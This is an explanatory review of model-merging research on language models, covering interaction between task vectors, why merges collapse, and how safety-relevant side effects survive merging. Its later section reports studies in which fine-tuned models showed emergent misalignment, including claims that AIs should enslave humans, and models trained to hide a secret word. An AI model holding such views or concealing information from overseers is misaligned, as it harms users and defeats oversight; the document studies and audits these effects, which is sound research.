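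All eight pairs matched the prediction when averaged over six kinds of prompt. This is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because the pairs share adapters. To allow for this, the researchers checked all 12 ways of assigning the four original tasks to the predicted groups. Only the assignment they had predicted scores eight out of eight, so p = 1/12, or 0.083, the smallest p-value possible with this design. The researchers recorded their predictions in their own dated files, not in a public registry.

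The results varied widely between prompt types. For the safety+translation merge, the ratio was 3.8 per cent on maths prompts and 38.7 per cent on summarisation prompts. All eight comparisons also held on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but only four held on code prompts and three on maths prompts, which is no better than guessing. On code prompts, maths+summarisation had more interaction than any of the four pairs in the "high" group. An engineer could use the ordering as a rough guide to which merges to check first, but not to predict how a given merge will behave on a particular kind of input.

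### The same prompts in a different format

The most surprising result comes from leaving the prompts alone and changing only the text around them. Zhu and colleagues took 60 programming problems from two public benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and presented them in three formats:

- As plain text, the problems gave a difference between code+safety and code+maths of 6.9 points (3.7 to 10.9).
- The Alpaca template is a short fixed text that introduces an instruction and marks where the response should begin. The researchers had used it to train all the adapters. With the problems inside it, the difference fell to 0.3 points (−0.2 to 0.9).
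- ChatML is the format that Qwen's chat models use to mark who is speaking, and none of the adapters had trained on it. The difference there was 12.5 points (7.7 to 20.9).

The researchers had predicted that the difference would collapse in ChatML too. It did not, so the collapse seems to depend on whether the adapters trained on the template, not just on whether one is present. In a follow-up, Zhu attributes the collapse to the ratio's denominator, because the training template moves the merged model about 13 times further from the base while the interaction does not shrink. The collapse may occur only when two task vectors are merged, since the ratio inside the same template was 0.3 per cent for two vectors and 82 per cent for six.

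If people will use the merged model only inside the training template, the small ratio seems to be the right one for them. Problems arise when someone tests a merge in one format and people use it in another. This is easy to do by accident, since adapters from different developers often come with different templates, and a model that completes code inside an editor may receive no template at all.

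Zhu and colleagues also argue that benchmarks that run the model's code, like the training template, fail to detect the interaction. The evidence for this is weaker. On MBPP+, the difference in the interaction of pass@1 scores was −0.1 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 2.4, which rules out a large effect. The interval on HumanEval+, given earlier, is too wide to rule one out. It is also unclear how closely the two measures should agree, because a change in the probabilities for the first token may not affect whether the finished program works.

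Three seeds is a small number for a study of this kind. If there were no difference between two merges, the predicted one would still do better on all three seeds one time in eight by chance. The code and instruction results are credible because they were consistent across all three seeds in every model. The figures for individual prompt types, with 60 prompts each, are less reliable.

The ratio also applies only to plain addition. TIES, a popular merging method, drops the smallest entries of each task vector and, where two vectors push a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the side with the greater total. When Zhu and colleagues used it, the merged change was 40 to 70 per cent as large as the plain sum, so the additive prediction overshot everywhere and the measured discrepancy grew by a factor of 1.4 to 7. Much of that discrepancy comes from the deliberate trimming, so the ratio cannot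 show whether TIES reduces interaction.

### Can the weights alone predict interaction?

Predicting interaction from the task vectors alone, without running any models, would take much less computation. The usual candidate for a predictor is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Another is sign conflict, the share of weights that one vector raises and the other lowers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that Ilharco and colleagues only speculated that addition works because task vectors are nearly perpendicular, and did not test whether additivity depends on this.

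The two-weight product network shows that perpendicular changes can interact. Most of the evidence also suggests that cosine similarity is not a useful guide to interaction in practice. In Zhu's follow-up, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and measured interaction was only 0.25, though nine pairs of tasks are too few for a firm conclusion.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, two vectors for the same task had an average cosine similarity only 0.018 higher than two vectors for different tasks. Measured by angle, two runs of the same training therefore differ almost as much as runs on different tasks. Yet on code prompts, the two code vectors from different seeds interacted more than code and safety did. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues could not detect even this slight clustering by task, although the difference between code+safety and code+maths was as large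 as before.

*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested the geometric view by merging adapters for different subjects, either with a plain average or by averaging their directions and lengths separately. The researchers reasoned that the second method should do better if overlapping directions cause interference. The two methods tied on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the researchers concluded that angles between adapters only weakly predict how well they combine.

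That conclusion may be right, but this experiment is a weak test of it. The merged Llama models answered about 0.5 per cent of the questions correctly, no better than the 0.7 per cent the model scored without any subject adapter. Single adapters averaged 12 per cent on the three subjects where they were checked. Both methods had lost almost everything the adapters had learned, and two merges that fail this badly will score about the same whatever caused the failure. The methods are also very similar. For two adapters of equal length, both averages point in exactly the same direction, whatever the angle between the adapters. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the tie to updates that are "nearly collinear", but the mean cosine similarities they report, 0.15 for Llama and 0.10 for Mistral, correspond to angles of more than 80 degrees.

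A better test comes from image models. In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on six tasks and added 0.4 of one task's vector, τ_B, to a model already fine-tuned on another task, A. Across the 30 ordered pairs of tasks, the loss of accuracy on task A had a correlation of only 0.12 with cosine similarity. It had a correlation of 0.75 with a forecast based on the derivative of the outputs, which measures how task A's logits begin to change as τ_B is added. Computing the forecast requires some unlabelled images from task A but not the merged model.

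The accuracy of the predicted change in the logits depends heavily on where one computes the derivative. Hidekel and Raviv compared the predicted change with the actual change when they added 0.2 of τ_B. The cosine similarity was 0.95 for the derivative at the model for task A and 0.12 for the derivative at the base model.

This gap measures interaction. If τ_A and τ_B were additive, adding τ_B would have the same effect on both models, so the two derivatives would be equal. In CLIP they have similar lengths but point in almost unrelated directions, so on task A's images the interaction is at least as large as the effect of τ_B. Merging still works because that effect is small. Adding 0.4 of τ_B changed accuracy on task A by only 0.6 points on average. For these models, locality seems to explain the success of task arithmetic better than additivity does.

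Language models may be closer to additive. In Hidekel and Raviv's pilot runs on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the derivative at the base had a cosine similarity of about 0.53 with the actual change, though they tested only two pairs of tasks.

They also found that the derivative stays almost as accurate when the weights move a long way in a random direction, but becomes very inaccurate when the weights move the same distance back along τ_A. This agrees with the tiny ratio that Zhu and colleagues measured for random directions in language models. Both results fit the earlier point that interaction depends on uᵀHv, not on the angle between the vectors.

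*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* cites an experiment in which Xiong and colleagues artificially raised the cosine similarity between task vectors without changing how well each worked alone, and the merged model collapsed. It also cites Marczak and colleagues, who found only a weak correlation between cosine similarity and the gain from merging. Both results can hold if high cosine similarity does harm but rarely occurs. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* itself compares two agents whose task vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.06 and 0.10 and signs that agreed about as often as expected by chance. When nearly every pair of task vectors is close to perpendicular, neither cosine similarity nor sign conflict varies enough to distinguish good merges from bad ones.

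Other properties of the weights do better, at least for predicting whether a merge works. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that grows with the size of the differences between task vectors. The score identified five of seven disastrous merges, with no false alarms among 15 harmless ones. For the same merges, sign conflict predicted in the wrong direction. *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 measures on 190 pairs of CLIP models and found that none predicted merged accuracy well enough alone. Weighted combinations reached correlations of 0.45 to 0.70, and their most consistent components were comparisons of the two models' gradients, which require running the models on data. Both studies predict accuracy after merging rather than interaction.

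### A protocol for testing a merge

Since the weights are a poor guide, Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring interaction directly, in three steps:

1. Test the merged model on raw prompts of the kinds it will receive in use, outside the template used to train the adapters.
2. Measure a second merge that shares one of the task vectors, with all the vectors scaled to the same length, and report the difference between the two ratios instead of a single ratio.
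3. Keep benchmarks for deciding whether the model is good enough to deploy, and do not treat them as measurements of interaction.

The procedure needs the base model and both task vectors, so someone who has only the merged weights can't use it. The first step should probably include prompts in the deployment format as well as raw prompts, given how much the format changed the result.

The second step can also mislead if the task vectors in the comparison merge also interact heavily. On summarisation prompts, the ratio was 22.8 per cent for safety+summarisation and 20.3 per cent for maths+summarisation. Both merges are far from additive, but the difference of only 2.5 points looks reassuring. Reporting both ratios, with the numerator and denominator of each, would avoid this problem and also show when a template has changed only the denominator.

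## Is interaction between tasks what makes a merged model fail?

When merged language models collapse, the damage seems to come mainly from the separate changes made by each fine-tuned model, rather than from interaction between them. Zhu removed the interaction from merged models that had collapsed, and they stayed collapsed. Many merging methods instead assume that fine-tuned models change the same weights in conflicting ways, and that a merge goes wrong unless something reduces the conflict. Zhu's result suggests that measuring interaction may not be a good way to screen merges.

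### How merging methods try to reduce conflict

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) describes TIES as trimming each task vector, choosing a sign for each weight, and averaging only the entries with that sign. Suppose three task vectors change a weight by +0.5, +0.1 and −0.4. Trimming removes the +0.1, and TIES chooses the positive sign because 0.5 is larger than 0.4, so the merged change is +0.5. A plain average would be about +0.07, because the opposing changes nearly cancel.

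DARE deletes a random share of each task vector's entries and scales up the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90 per cent, it multiplies the rest by ten. Two task vectors treated this way overlap on only about 1 per cent of the weights, and the expected change to each weight stays the same. But each vector becomes about 3.2 times as long (the square root of ten).

Singular-vector methods treat each layer's weight change as a matrix and use singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input and writes to one direction in its output. Crisostomi argues that a few pieces account for most of a task vector because gradients have the same low-rank structure. With T tasks, TSV-Merge keeps the strongest 1/T of each task's pieces, adjusts them so that different tasks use perpendicular directions, and adds them up. Iso-C adds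 the task vectors first and then gives every piece of the sum the same strength.

None of these methods runs the model, so none of them can tell whether two changes interact, which even perpendicular changes can do.

### Averaging LoRA factors is a different merge

For LoRA adapters, it matters what gets averaged. Averaging two adapters' updates gives ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂), but averaging the thin matrices first gives

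½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

Averaging the two adapters' factors separately produces two mixed products, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, as adding the factors does. It also gives each adapter's own update a weight of a quarter, instead of the half it would get if the updates themselves were averaged. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) found that merging the factors separately typically reduced performance by over 10 per cent.

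*Mostly Reading* (2026) points out that some of that kind of loss comes from the smaller weights. With N adapters, factor averaging gives each adapter's own update a weight of 1/N² instead of 1/N. Dividing the summed factors by √N instead of N restores the 1/N, so any remaining loss comes from the mixed products. On eight image tasks, they still lowered performance by about ten points. For language-model adapters trained on documents, one test found no clear loss, with a difference of 0.009 in favour of the merge with the mixed products (−0.020 to 0.038).

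The mixed products change the weights in a way the engineer did not intend, which is a different problem from interaction in the sense used so far. Multiplying out each adapter before averaging avoids them. Some current work still averages the factors by default, including *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which presents a method for personalising models.

### How well merging works on current language models

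For each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, Hitit and colleagues took 12 fine-tuned versions from a public repository, merged random subsets of them, and scored the merged models on 16 general benchmarks. Before merging, the fine-tuned versions scored 1.1 points below their base models on average, and only a quarter of them beat their base.

Plain task arithmetic did best among the basic methods. It beat the base model in about half of the two-model merges and in every merge of six or more models. Merging all 12 models gained 1.0 points on average with task arithmetic and 0.1 with TIES, but lost 2.4 with TSV-Merge and 5.4 with Iso-C. TSV-Merge and Iso-C also moved the weights much further from the base than the other methods did, and Hitit and colleagues found that this distance correlated strongly with the loss of accuracy.

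They also report that merges beat the best individual fine-tuned model in three of the four cases. I would not rely on this for the two Qwen models, because in the same table 75 and 67 per cent of the individual models beat the supposed best one.

A merged model's gain over its base model on general benchmarks does not show that it kept what the specialists had learned. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, instead compared merged models with the specialists. They merged eight models at a time, each fine-tuned on one task from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. With every method except DARE, the merged models lost an average of 13 to 34 per cent of the specialists' accuracy, depending on the base model. The average loss with DARE was 21 to 66 per cent.

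Average scores hide large differences between tasks. When Cao and colleagues averaged the weights of eight Qwen2.5-7B specialists, accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 96.0 to 94.5 per cent. On WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, it fell from 78.9 to 19.7 per cent. WNLI has two possible answers, so the merged model did far worse than random guessing.

### What predicts collapse?

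In the GLUE experiments, the choice of task had a significant effect on the loss (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶), but the choice of merging method did not (p = 0.58). Cao and colleagues conclude that some tasks are incompatible whatever the method. To look for a predictor of the loss, they merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists. Four measures of conflict between the weights, including sign disagreement and cosine similarity, had no significant correlation with the loss under any of the five methods.

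Comparing the specialists' internal states worked better. Cao and colleagues ran both models on the same inputs and measured the distance between their last-layer states. This distance correlated significantly with the loss under every method except DARE. They report p-values but not the size of the correlations, so it is hard to tell how useful the measure would be in practice.

For merges of eight models, they turned these distances into a difficulty score for each task. The score seems good at finding the worst outlier but poor at ranking the rest, so their claim that every task that collapsed had a much higher score than the others is too strong. In one group, the task with the highest score (8.15) lost about three-quarters of its performance under plain averaging. But two other tasks in the group lost 30 and 40 per cent, and their scores (1.62 and 1.94) were below those of three tasks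 that lost only around 10 per cent or gained slightly.

The core of their theoretical argument is that if two specialists' internal states are a distance Δ apart, no merged state can be closer than Δ/2 to both. This limits how well a merged model can imitate both specialists' states on the same inputs, but it does not determine how much accuracy is lost. The full theorem also assumes that every weighted average of the specialists has an equally low training loss, which, taken literally, rules out collapse.

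Incompatible tasks can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the same two tasks can merge well or badly. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them did no harm. The researchers then continued training both models for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each model got better at its own kind of text, but the merged model now scored 20.3 points below the base model.

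Conflict between tasks isn't necessary for a merge to fail either. One of Lee and colleagues' collapsed merges combined Qwen2.5-Coder with Coder-Instruct, whose task vectors are nearly identical. Their default recipe averages two task vectors and then halves the result, so this merge was roughly the base model plus half of the Coder vector. The base scored 68.1 per cent and the full Coder model 64.8, but the merge scored 39.3. This looks like an extreme case of single-change nonlinearity. However, the merge probably changed only the feed-forward layers and left attention at its base values, and that mismatch may have contributed to the drop.

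### Tracing interaction through the network

Zhu tested the role of interaction more directly by removing it. The main experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same kinds of adapter as the earlier measurements of the interaction ratio. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which updates a vector for every token, called the state. Zhu applies the four-model interaction formula to hₗ, the state entering block l at the last token of the prompt. The result, Iₗ, which Zhu calls the cross-term, is the interaction that has built up before block l.

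To measure how much interaction each block creates, Zhu gives all four versions of the block the same input, the additive state hₗ(u) + hₗ(v) − hₗ(base). Any four-way difference in their outputs must have arisen inside that block. Comparing the merged block's output on its real input with its output on the additive state shows how much existing interaction it passed on. A third term accounts for the difference between the single-task models' states and the additive state, and Zhu counts this as new interaction too.

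By this accounting, about 69 per cent of the interaction leaving a block came from the previous block. Blocks in the second half of the network also amplified it by about 8 per cent each, which alone would nearly triple it over 14 blocks. A small interaction created early can therefore be much larger by the time it reaches the output.

To erase the interaction, Zhu subtracts Iₗ from the merged model's state at one block and lets the rest of the network run. This puts the state exactly where it would be if the two changes had added up to that point. Each control subtracts a vector of the same length that is wrong in one respect:

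- The vector comes from a calculation that uses a different task in place of one of the two.
- It combines the right states with the wrong signs.
- It comes from a different prompt.
- It points in a random direction.

On code prompts, erasure reduced the code+safety merge's interaction ratio by about 19 per cent, averaged over five depths. All four controls increased the ratio in every seed. Vectors exactly perpendicular to the interaction also increased it, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance of the right size would have reduced the ratio.

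The effect of erasing the interaction depends strongly on depth, which the average hides. When Zhu erased the interaction at block 3 or block 8, it grew back to at least 99 per cent of its original size by the end of the network, in almost exactly the same direction. After erasure at block 20, it grew back to 84 per cent. The later blocks still contain both weight changes and receive the effects of both, so they create the interaction again and amplify it. Erasing it early changed almost nothing in the output, while erasing it at block 25 reduced the ratio by 56 per cent.

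### Erasing the interaction from a collapsed merge

The two-task merges could not test whether interaction causes collapse, because they had lost almost no ability. Zhu therefore looked for a merge that had lost ability, and found one by adding all six task vectors at 1.5 times their normal strength. Code scores fell from about 0.9 for the single-task models to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in the three seeds. With six tasks, the interaction is the merged state minus the base state and the six separate shifts, so it includes interactions among every pair and every larger group of tasks.

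Before running the test, Zhu decided that recovering a quarter of the lost score would count as a repair. Erasing the interaction at blocks 14, 20 and 25 did not recover that much. At block 25 the code scores did not change, even though the erased vector was about twice as long as the state. Doubling the interaction did further damage, taking one seed from 0.40 to zero. Interaction can evidently break a model, but this model's original failure had another cause.

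The one exception was erasure at block 8, which recovered about 30 per cent of the loss in two seeds and made the third much worse. Zhu had excluded that depth from the test in advance, expecting the interaction to reappear.

Perhaps erasing the interaction removed something harmful but did equal damage by pushing the model into an unnatural state. If so, erasing a small part of it should help, because the benefit would shrink in proportion to the amount erased and the damage would shrink faster. Zhu erased 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the interaction and measured how well the model predicted a specialist's answers. At block 25, the amount erased made almost no difference.

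A more serious objection is that the erasure happened only once, at the end of the prompt, while the model creates new interaction with every token it generates. To test this, Zhu ran eight models side by side: the base, the six single-task models and the merge. At every token, Zhu reset the merged model's state to the base state plus the six separate shifts, at up to three late blocks. This recovered 27 per cent of the lost score in one seed and lowered the score in the other two. The scores were between 0.25 and 0.39, compared with about 0.9 for the single-task models.

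The additive prediction, which sums the six separate shifts and leaves out their interaction, also gave a broken model. Zhu concludes that the separate shifts cause the damage, rather than the interaction between them.

I think this is right about interaction but a little too strong about the displacements. The sum of six shifts is a state that no training run produced, and the later blocks may process it poorly even if each shift is harmless alone. Resetting the state only a quarter of the way also raised the code score in all three seeds, by 0.01 to 0.24, though it made the model worse at predicting the specialists' answers. Zhu has no explanation for this.

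A merged model can fail even when the effects of its adapters add exactly. Suppose a code adapter puts the right token 2 logits ahead of the next most likely token, and five other adapters each reduce that lead by 0.5. The right token ends up 0.5 logits behind, so the model gets the answer wrong. The problem is a lack of locality, since five adapters are changing the output on a task that isn't theirs. In this case, an interaction of +1 logit in the right token's favor would fix the answer.

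So interaction between tasks is neither necessary nor sufficient for a merged model to fail. Merging failed for the CLIP networks that started from random weights, even though they were exactly additive, and it worked for Hidekel and Raviv's pairs of CLIP models despite interaction.

Shrinking the task vectors prevents collapse, but it also shrinks the interaction, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Lee and colleagues took a merge of maths and code models that scored 49.5 per cent, compared with 68.0 for the base model, and scaled the weight change down to 2.2 per cent of its length. The score returned to 68.1, but scaling the change down this far mostly undoes the merge. Their own repair method, PRISM, makes a change of the same length but concentrates it on 0.1 per cent of the weights. It scored slightly above the base model on coding but only 30.2 per cent on a set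 of competition maths problems, where the maths specialist scored 53.6.

### Why a template can hide interaction

Putting prompts in the template used to train the adapters lowers the interaction ratio by increasing its denominator rather than by reducing the interaction. The denominator is how far the merged model's output moves from the base model's, on average. It rose from 0.025 to 0.32 on the Jensen–Shannon scale when Zhu put code prompts in the template. An interaction of 0.002 is 8 per cent of the first figure and 0.6 per cent of the second.

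Inside the network, each block created 1.7 to 1.8 times as much interaction with the template as without it. Erasing the interaction removed a similar absolute amount in both cases, even though the effect on the ratio was 13 times smaller with the template.

Zhu repeated the comparison with two other instruction templates, and the ratio fell in all 18 cases. Ordinary text of the same length increased both the interaction and the movement, so the ratio stayed roughly the same. The instructions themselves therefore seem to matter, probably because they resemble the adapters' training data and activate both adapters strongly.

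The template no longer hides the interaction when more tasks are merged, because the interaction grew 111-fold between two and six task vectors while the movement stayed almost constant.

### Does less interaction mean a better merge?

If interaction caused the damage, the merging method with the least interaction should preserve the most ability. Zhu compared four methods on the same six task vectors, again at 1.5 times normal strength. The last column gives the average distance between the merged model's internal states and those of the specialists.

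| Method | Code score | Interaction ratio | Distance from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
| Plain addition | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

Choosing the merge with the lowest ratio would mean choosing plain addition, which scored half as well as TIES. This is partly because each method's ratio uses a different additive prediction, built from that method's own version of each task vector. When Zhu used the same prediction for all four methods, the reversal disappeared, but the four ratios lay within 0.015 of one another in each seed, while the code scores differed by at least 0.6.

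The ratio did better in Qwen2.5-7B, where it ranked the methods correctly in seven of nine combinations of seed and strength. But it again barely differed between methods in the most damaged merge, where the distance from the specialists' states ranked all four correctly on both school maths and programming problems. Four methods would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, so this result is encouraging but not strong by itself. It fits with Cao and colleagues' finding that internal states predict collapse better than the weights do.

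The table also gives some reason to doubt that TIES works by resolving conflicts between tasks. Trimming alone, without the step that resolves conflicting signs, gave about three-quarters of the improvement over plain addition. Trimming shortens the task vectors as well as reducing their overlap, so its benefit may have little to do with conflict. This would also help explain why TIES did so well here but barely improved on the base model in Hitit and colleagues' tests. Six task vectors at 1.5 times normal strength move the model too far, so shortening them helps, whereas the public models merged safely without it.

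### How far the erasure result extends

Zhu tested only rank-16 LoRA adapters, on Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and on Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama experiments covered how interaction travels through the network and did not include a collapsed merge. At 7 billion parameters, Zhu damaged the merged model by adding three task vectors at double strength, and erasure recovered at most 4 per cent of the loss. But only one of the three seeds met the study's definition of collapse, a 25 per cent drop in the code score. The score fell by 30.2 per cent for that seed and by 24.7 and 23.2 per cent for the others, so this second test was of moderate damage.

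The behavioural tests on the smaller model were also crude. The maths test had eight questions, and the specialist scored no better than the base model on the code test. Such tests can detect a model that has stopped working, but not one that has lost the skill its adapter added.

The biggest gap is that Zhu had to scale up the task vectors to make the merged model collapse. Lee and colleagues merged maths and code models that had been trained far more, and their merge collapsed without any scaling up. Interaction grows faster than the separate effects as weight changes get larger, so it could contribute more to failures like that one. Testing this would require repeating the erasure experiment on those models.

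## Do safety behaviour and untrained behaviour survive merging?

Most tests of merging measure performance on the tasks the source models were trained to do. But fine-tuning also changes untrained behaviour, and some of these side effects matter more for safety than the tasks do. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested how merging affects two of them, one harmful and one useful. A side effect's survival depended mainly on whether both source models had it.

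### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, sometimes claiming that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code with prompts that explicitly asked for it.

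Other researchers got similar results with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Zhou and Rodolà used public LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B that were trained on these two kinds of advice. Each adapter produces a narrow harm that it was trained on (bad answers in its own field) and a broad harm that it was not directly trained on (misaligned answers to general questions).

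To compare the two harms fairly, they used eight general questions and a version of each that was set in a hospital or a financial firm. For example, a question from someone who feels bored becomes one from someone who feels bored while waiting in a bank. A language model judged the answers, and the rate of harm is the share of coherent answers it marked as misaligned.

### A partner with the same side effect

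Each merged weight change was (1 − λ) times the misaligned adapter plus λ times a partner. The partner was either the other misaligned adapter or a benign one, rescaled to the same length in each part of the network. The table gives the broad misalignment that remained, as a percentage of the misaligned adapter's own rate when the partner was benign, or of the weighted average of the two adapters' separate rates when both were misaligned.

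| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

Merging the medical adapter at half strength with a benign adapter produces almost no broad misalignment, but merging two misaligned adapters at half strength each produces nearly the full effect. This is probably because the two misaligned adapters push the model in much the same direction, so two halves push about as far as one whole adapter, and because the rate of misaligned answers rises steeply with the size of the push. The financial adapters also lost their effect more slowly than the medical ones, so they may account for more than half of the remaining effect.

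There is some independent support for a shared direction. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) describes a line of research that attributes emergent misalignment to fine-tuning strengthening a misaligned persona already latent in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* argues for a version of this account. If the account is right, two adapters trained on unrelated harmful data could easily reinforce each other.

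### The narrow harm fades last

Merging with a benign partner reduced both the narrow harm and the broad misalignment, but it reduced the broad misalignment more. For the Qwen medical adapter at λ = 0.4, 10 per cent of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37 per cent of the bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two harms in four adapters at seven values of λ, and found that the narrow harm survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 comparisons and the broad harm in none. Two other partners, trained on maths and on retrieval, gave the same pattern.

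This is a problem for anyone who checks a merged model only for broad misalignment. Suppose the original adapter gives misaligned answers to 30 per cent of general questions and 60 per cent of medical ones. At λ = 0.4, these rates would fall to about 3 per cent for general questions and 22 per cent for medical ones. An auditor who sampled 50 general answers would have about a one in five chance of seeing no misaligned ones, even though more than a fifth of the medical answers would still be misaligned.

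Even a true rate of zero on the general questions would not rule out other broad changes. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, then compared results on the eight standard questions with separate tests of eight kinds of harmful behaviour. The models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the standard questions, but discrimination had risen by 18 per cent of the maximum possible increase. Models trained on one set of flawed maths answers also scored 0.00, but deception had risen by 31 per cent of its maximum possible increase. Scores on the standard questions tracked the average change across all eight behaviours well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but they are much less useful for finding out which behaviours changed.

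Merging can also remove both harms. Zhou and Rodolà repeated some merges without rescaling the partner, which is how an engineer would normally merge. With the maths adapter, the narrow harm still outlasted the broad one. With the retrieval adapter, which strongly aligned the model, a 10 per cent share eliminated both.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated harmful and corrective fine-tuning, and found that an apparently rapid return to good behaviour largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Merging differs from further training, but a benign adapter that changes the length or format of answers might also seem to remove more harm than it does.

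### Why would one harm outlast the other?

Zhou and Rodolà think the adapter stores the narrow harm more redundantly than the broad harm. To test this without a merge partner, they kept random subsets of an adapter's entries and set the rest to zero. The narrow harm survived better in all 30 comparisons. With 60 per cent of the entries left, the Qwen adapters kept about 30 per cent of the narrow harm and at most about 10 per cent of the broad harm.

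The same pattern could arise without any difference in redundancy, because equal changes in log-odds can produce different proportional changes in rates. For example, if the narrow harm starts at 88 per cent and the broad one at 27 per cent, a merge that lowers the log-odds of both by 2 reduces the rates to 50 and 5 per cent. The narrow harm then keeps 57 per cent of its original rate and the broad harm only 18 per cent. Zhou and Rodolà found no reversals when they moved the judge's cut-offs, which is reassuring about the judge, but comparing log-odds would better test this explanation. An auditor faces the same problem under either explanation, since users encounter harmful answers at the same rate.

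They also argue that the direction of a weight change matters more than its size. Keeping the largest quarter of the Qwen medical adapter's entries preserved 74 per cent of the broad harm and 86 per cent of the narrow harm, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. But a random quarter of the entries is a much smaller change than the largest quarter. Merges made with DARE, which deletes entries at random and rescales the rest, kept about as much of both harms as plain averages did. This suggests much of the loss in the random-quarter test came from shrinking the change.

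### An ability that merging did not rebuild

The useful side effect comes from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) collect activations from a target model and add them to the oracle's internal state at placeholder tokens in its prompt. The rest of the prompt is a plain-English question about those activations. The oracle's training tasks include answering questions about the target's instructions, classifying the text the target was processing, and predicting nearby words.

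Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that play a game of Taboo. Each target model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but was trained never to say it. The oracle has to name the word, although it was never trained on this task or on activations from any fine-tuned model. Their oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Training on more varied tasks usually improved oracles, even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

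Zhou and Rodolà merged two oracles for Qwen3-8B, one trained only to classify text and the other only to answer questions about instructions, and compared the merges with a joint oracle trained on both tasks. Neither single-task oracle found more than 9.5 per cent of the secret words, while the joint oracle found 23.7 per cent, more than their scores added together. The merges found between 6.2 and 12.6 per cent. The best merge kept 84 per cent of the joint oracle's classification ability, after allowing for chance, but only 53 per cent of its ability to find secret words.

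Zhou and Rodolà call the secret-word ability superadditive, but they are comparing training on two tasks together with training on them separately, not testing whether two weight changes add up. Most of the joint oracle's weight change cannot be reproduced by combining the parents' changes. The best weighted sum of the parents' changes accounts for 37 per cent of its squared length in Qwen3-8B and 30 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Using separate coefficients for each part of the network raises these figures only to 40 and 33 per cent.

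They then split the joint change into the part that the parents can reproduce and the part that they cannot. Four results for Qwen3-8B fit the interaction formula exactly:

| Weight change | Secret words found |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Part the parents can reproduce | 9.7% |
| Missing part alone | 0% |
| Both parts | 23.7% |

The interaction is 23.7 − 9.7 − 0 + 0 = 14 points. The missing part scores 0 alone, but adding it to the other part raises the score from 9.7 to 23.7. When Zhou and Rodolà gradually added it back, accuracy rose almost linearly, with no threshold at which the ability suddenly appeared. Some of the interaction may be an effect of the accuracy scale.

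Despite this result, the parents' weights might still be able to produce the ability. Fine-tuning runs on the same data can produce nearly perpendicular weight changes, as Zhu and colleagues found for their adapters. A second joint oracle, trained with a different random seed, might therefore also have a weight change mostly perpendicular to the first one's and still find the secret words just as well. Comparing two such oracles would show how much the missing 63 per cent matters.

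### Merges that do better than their parents

Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging "cannot create" a superadditive ability. Two older studies of language models suggest this is too strong, although one is a weaker counterexample than it looks.

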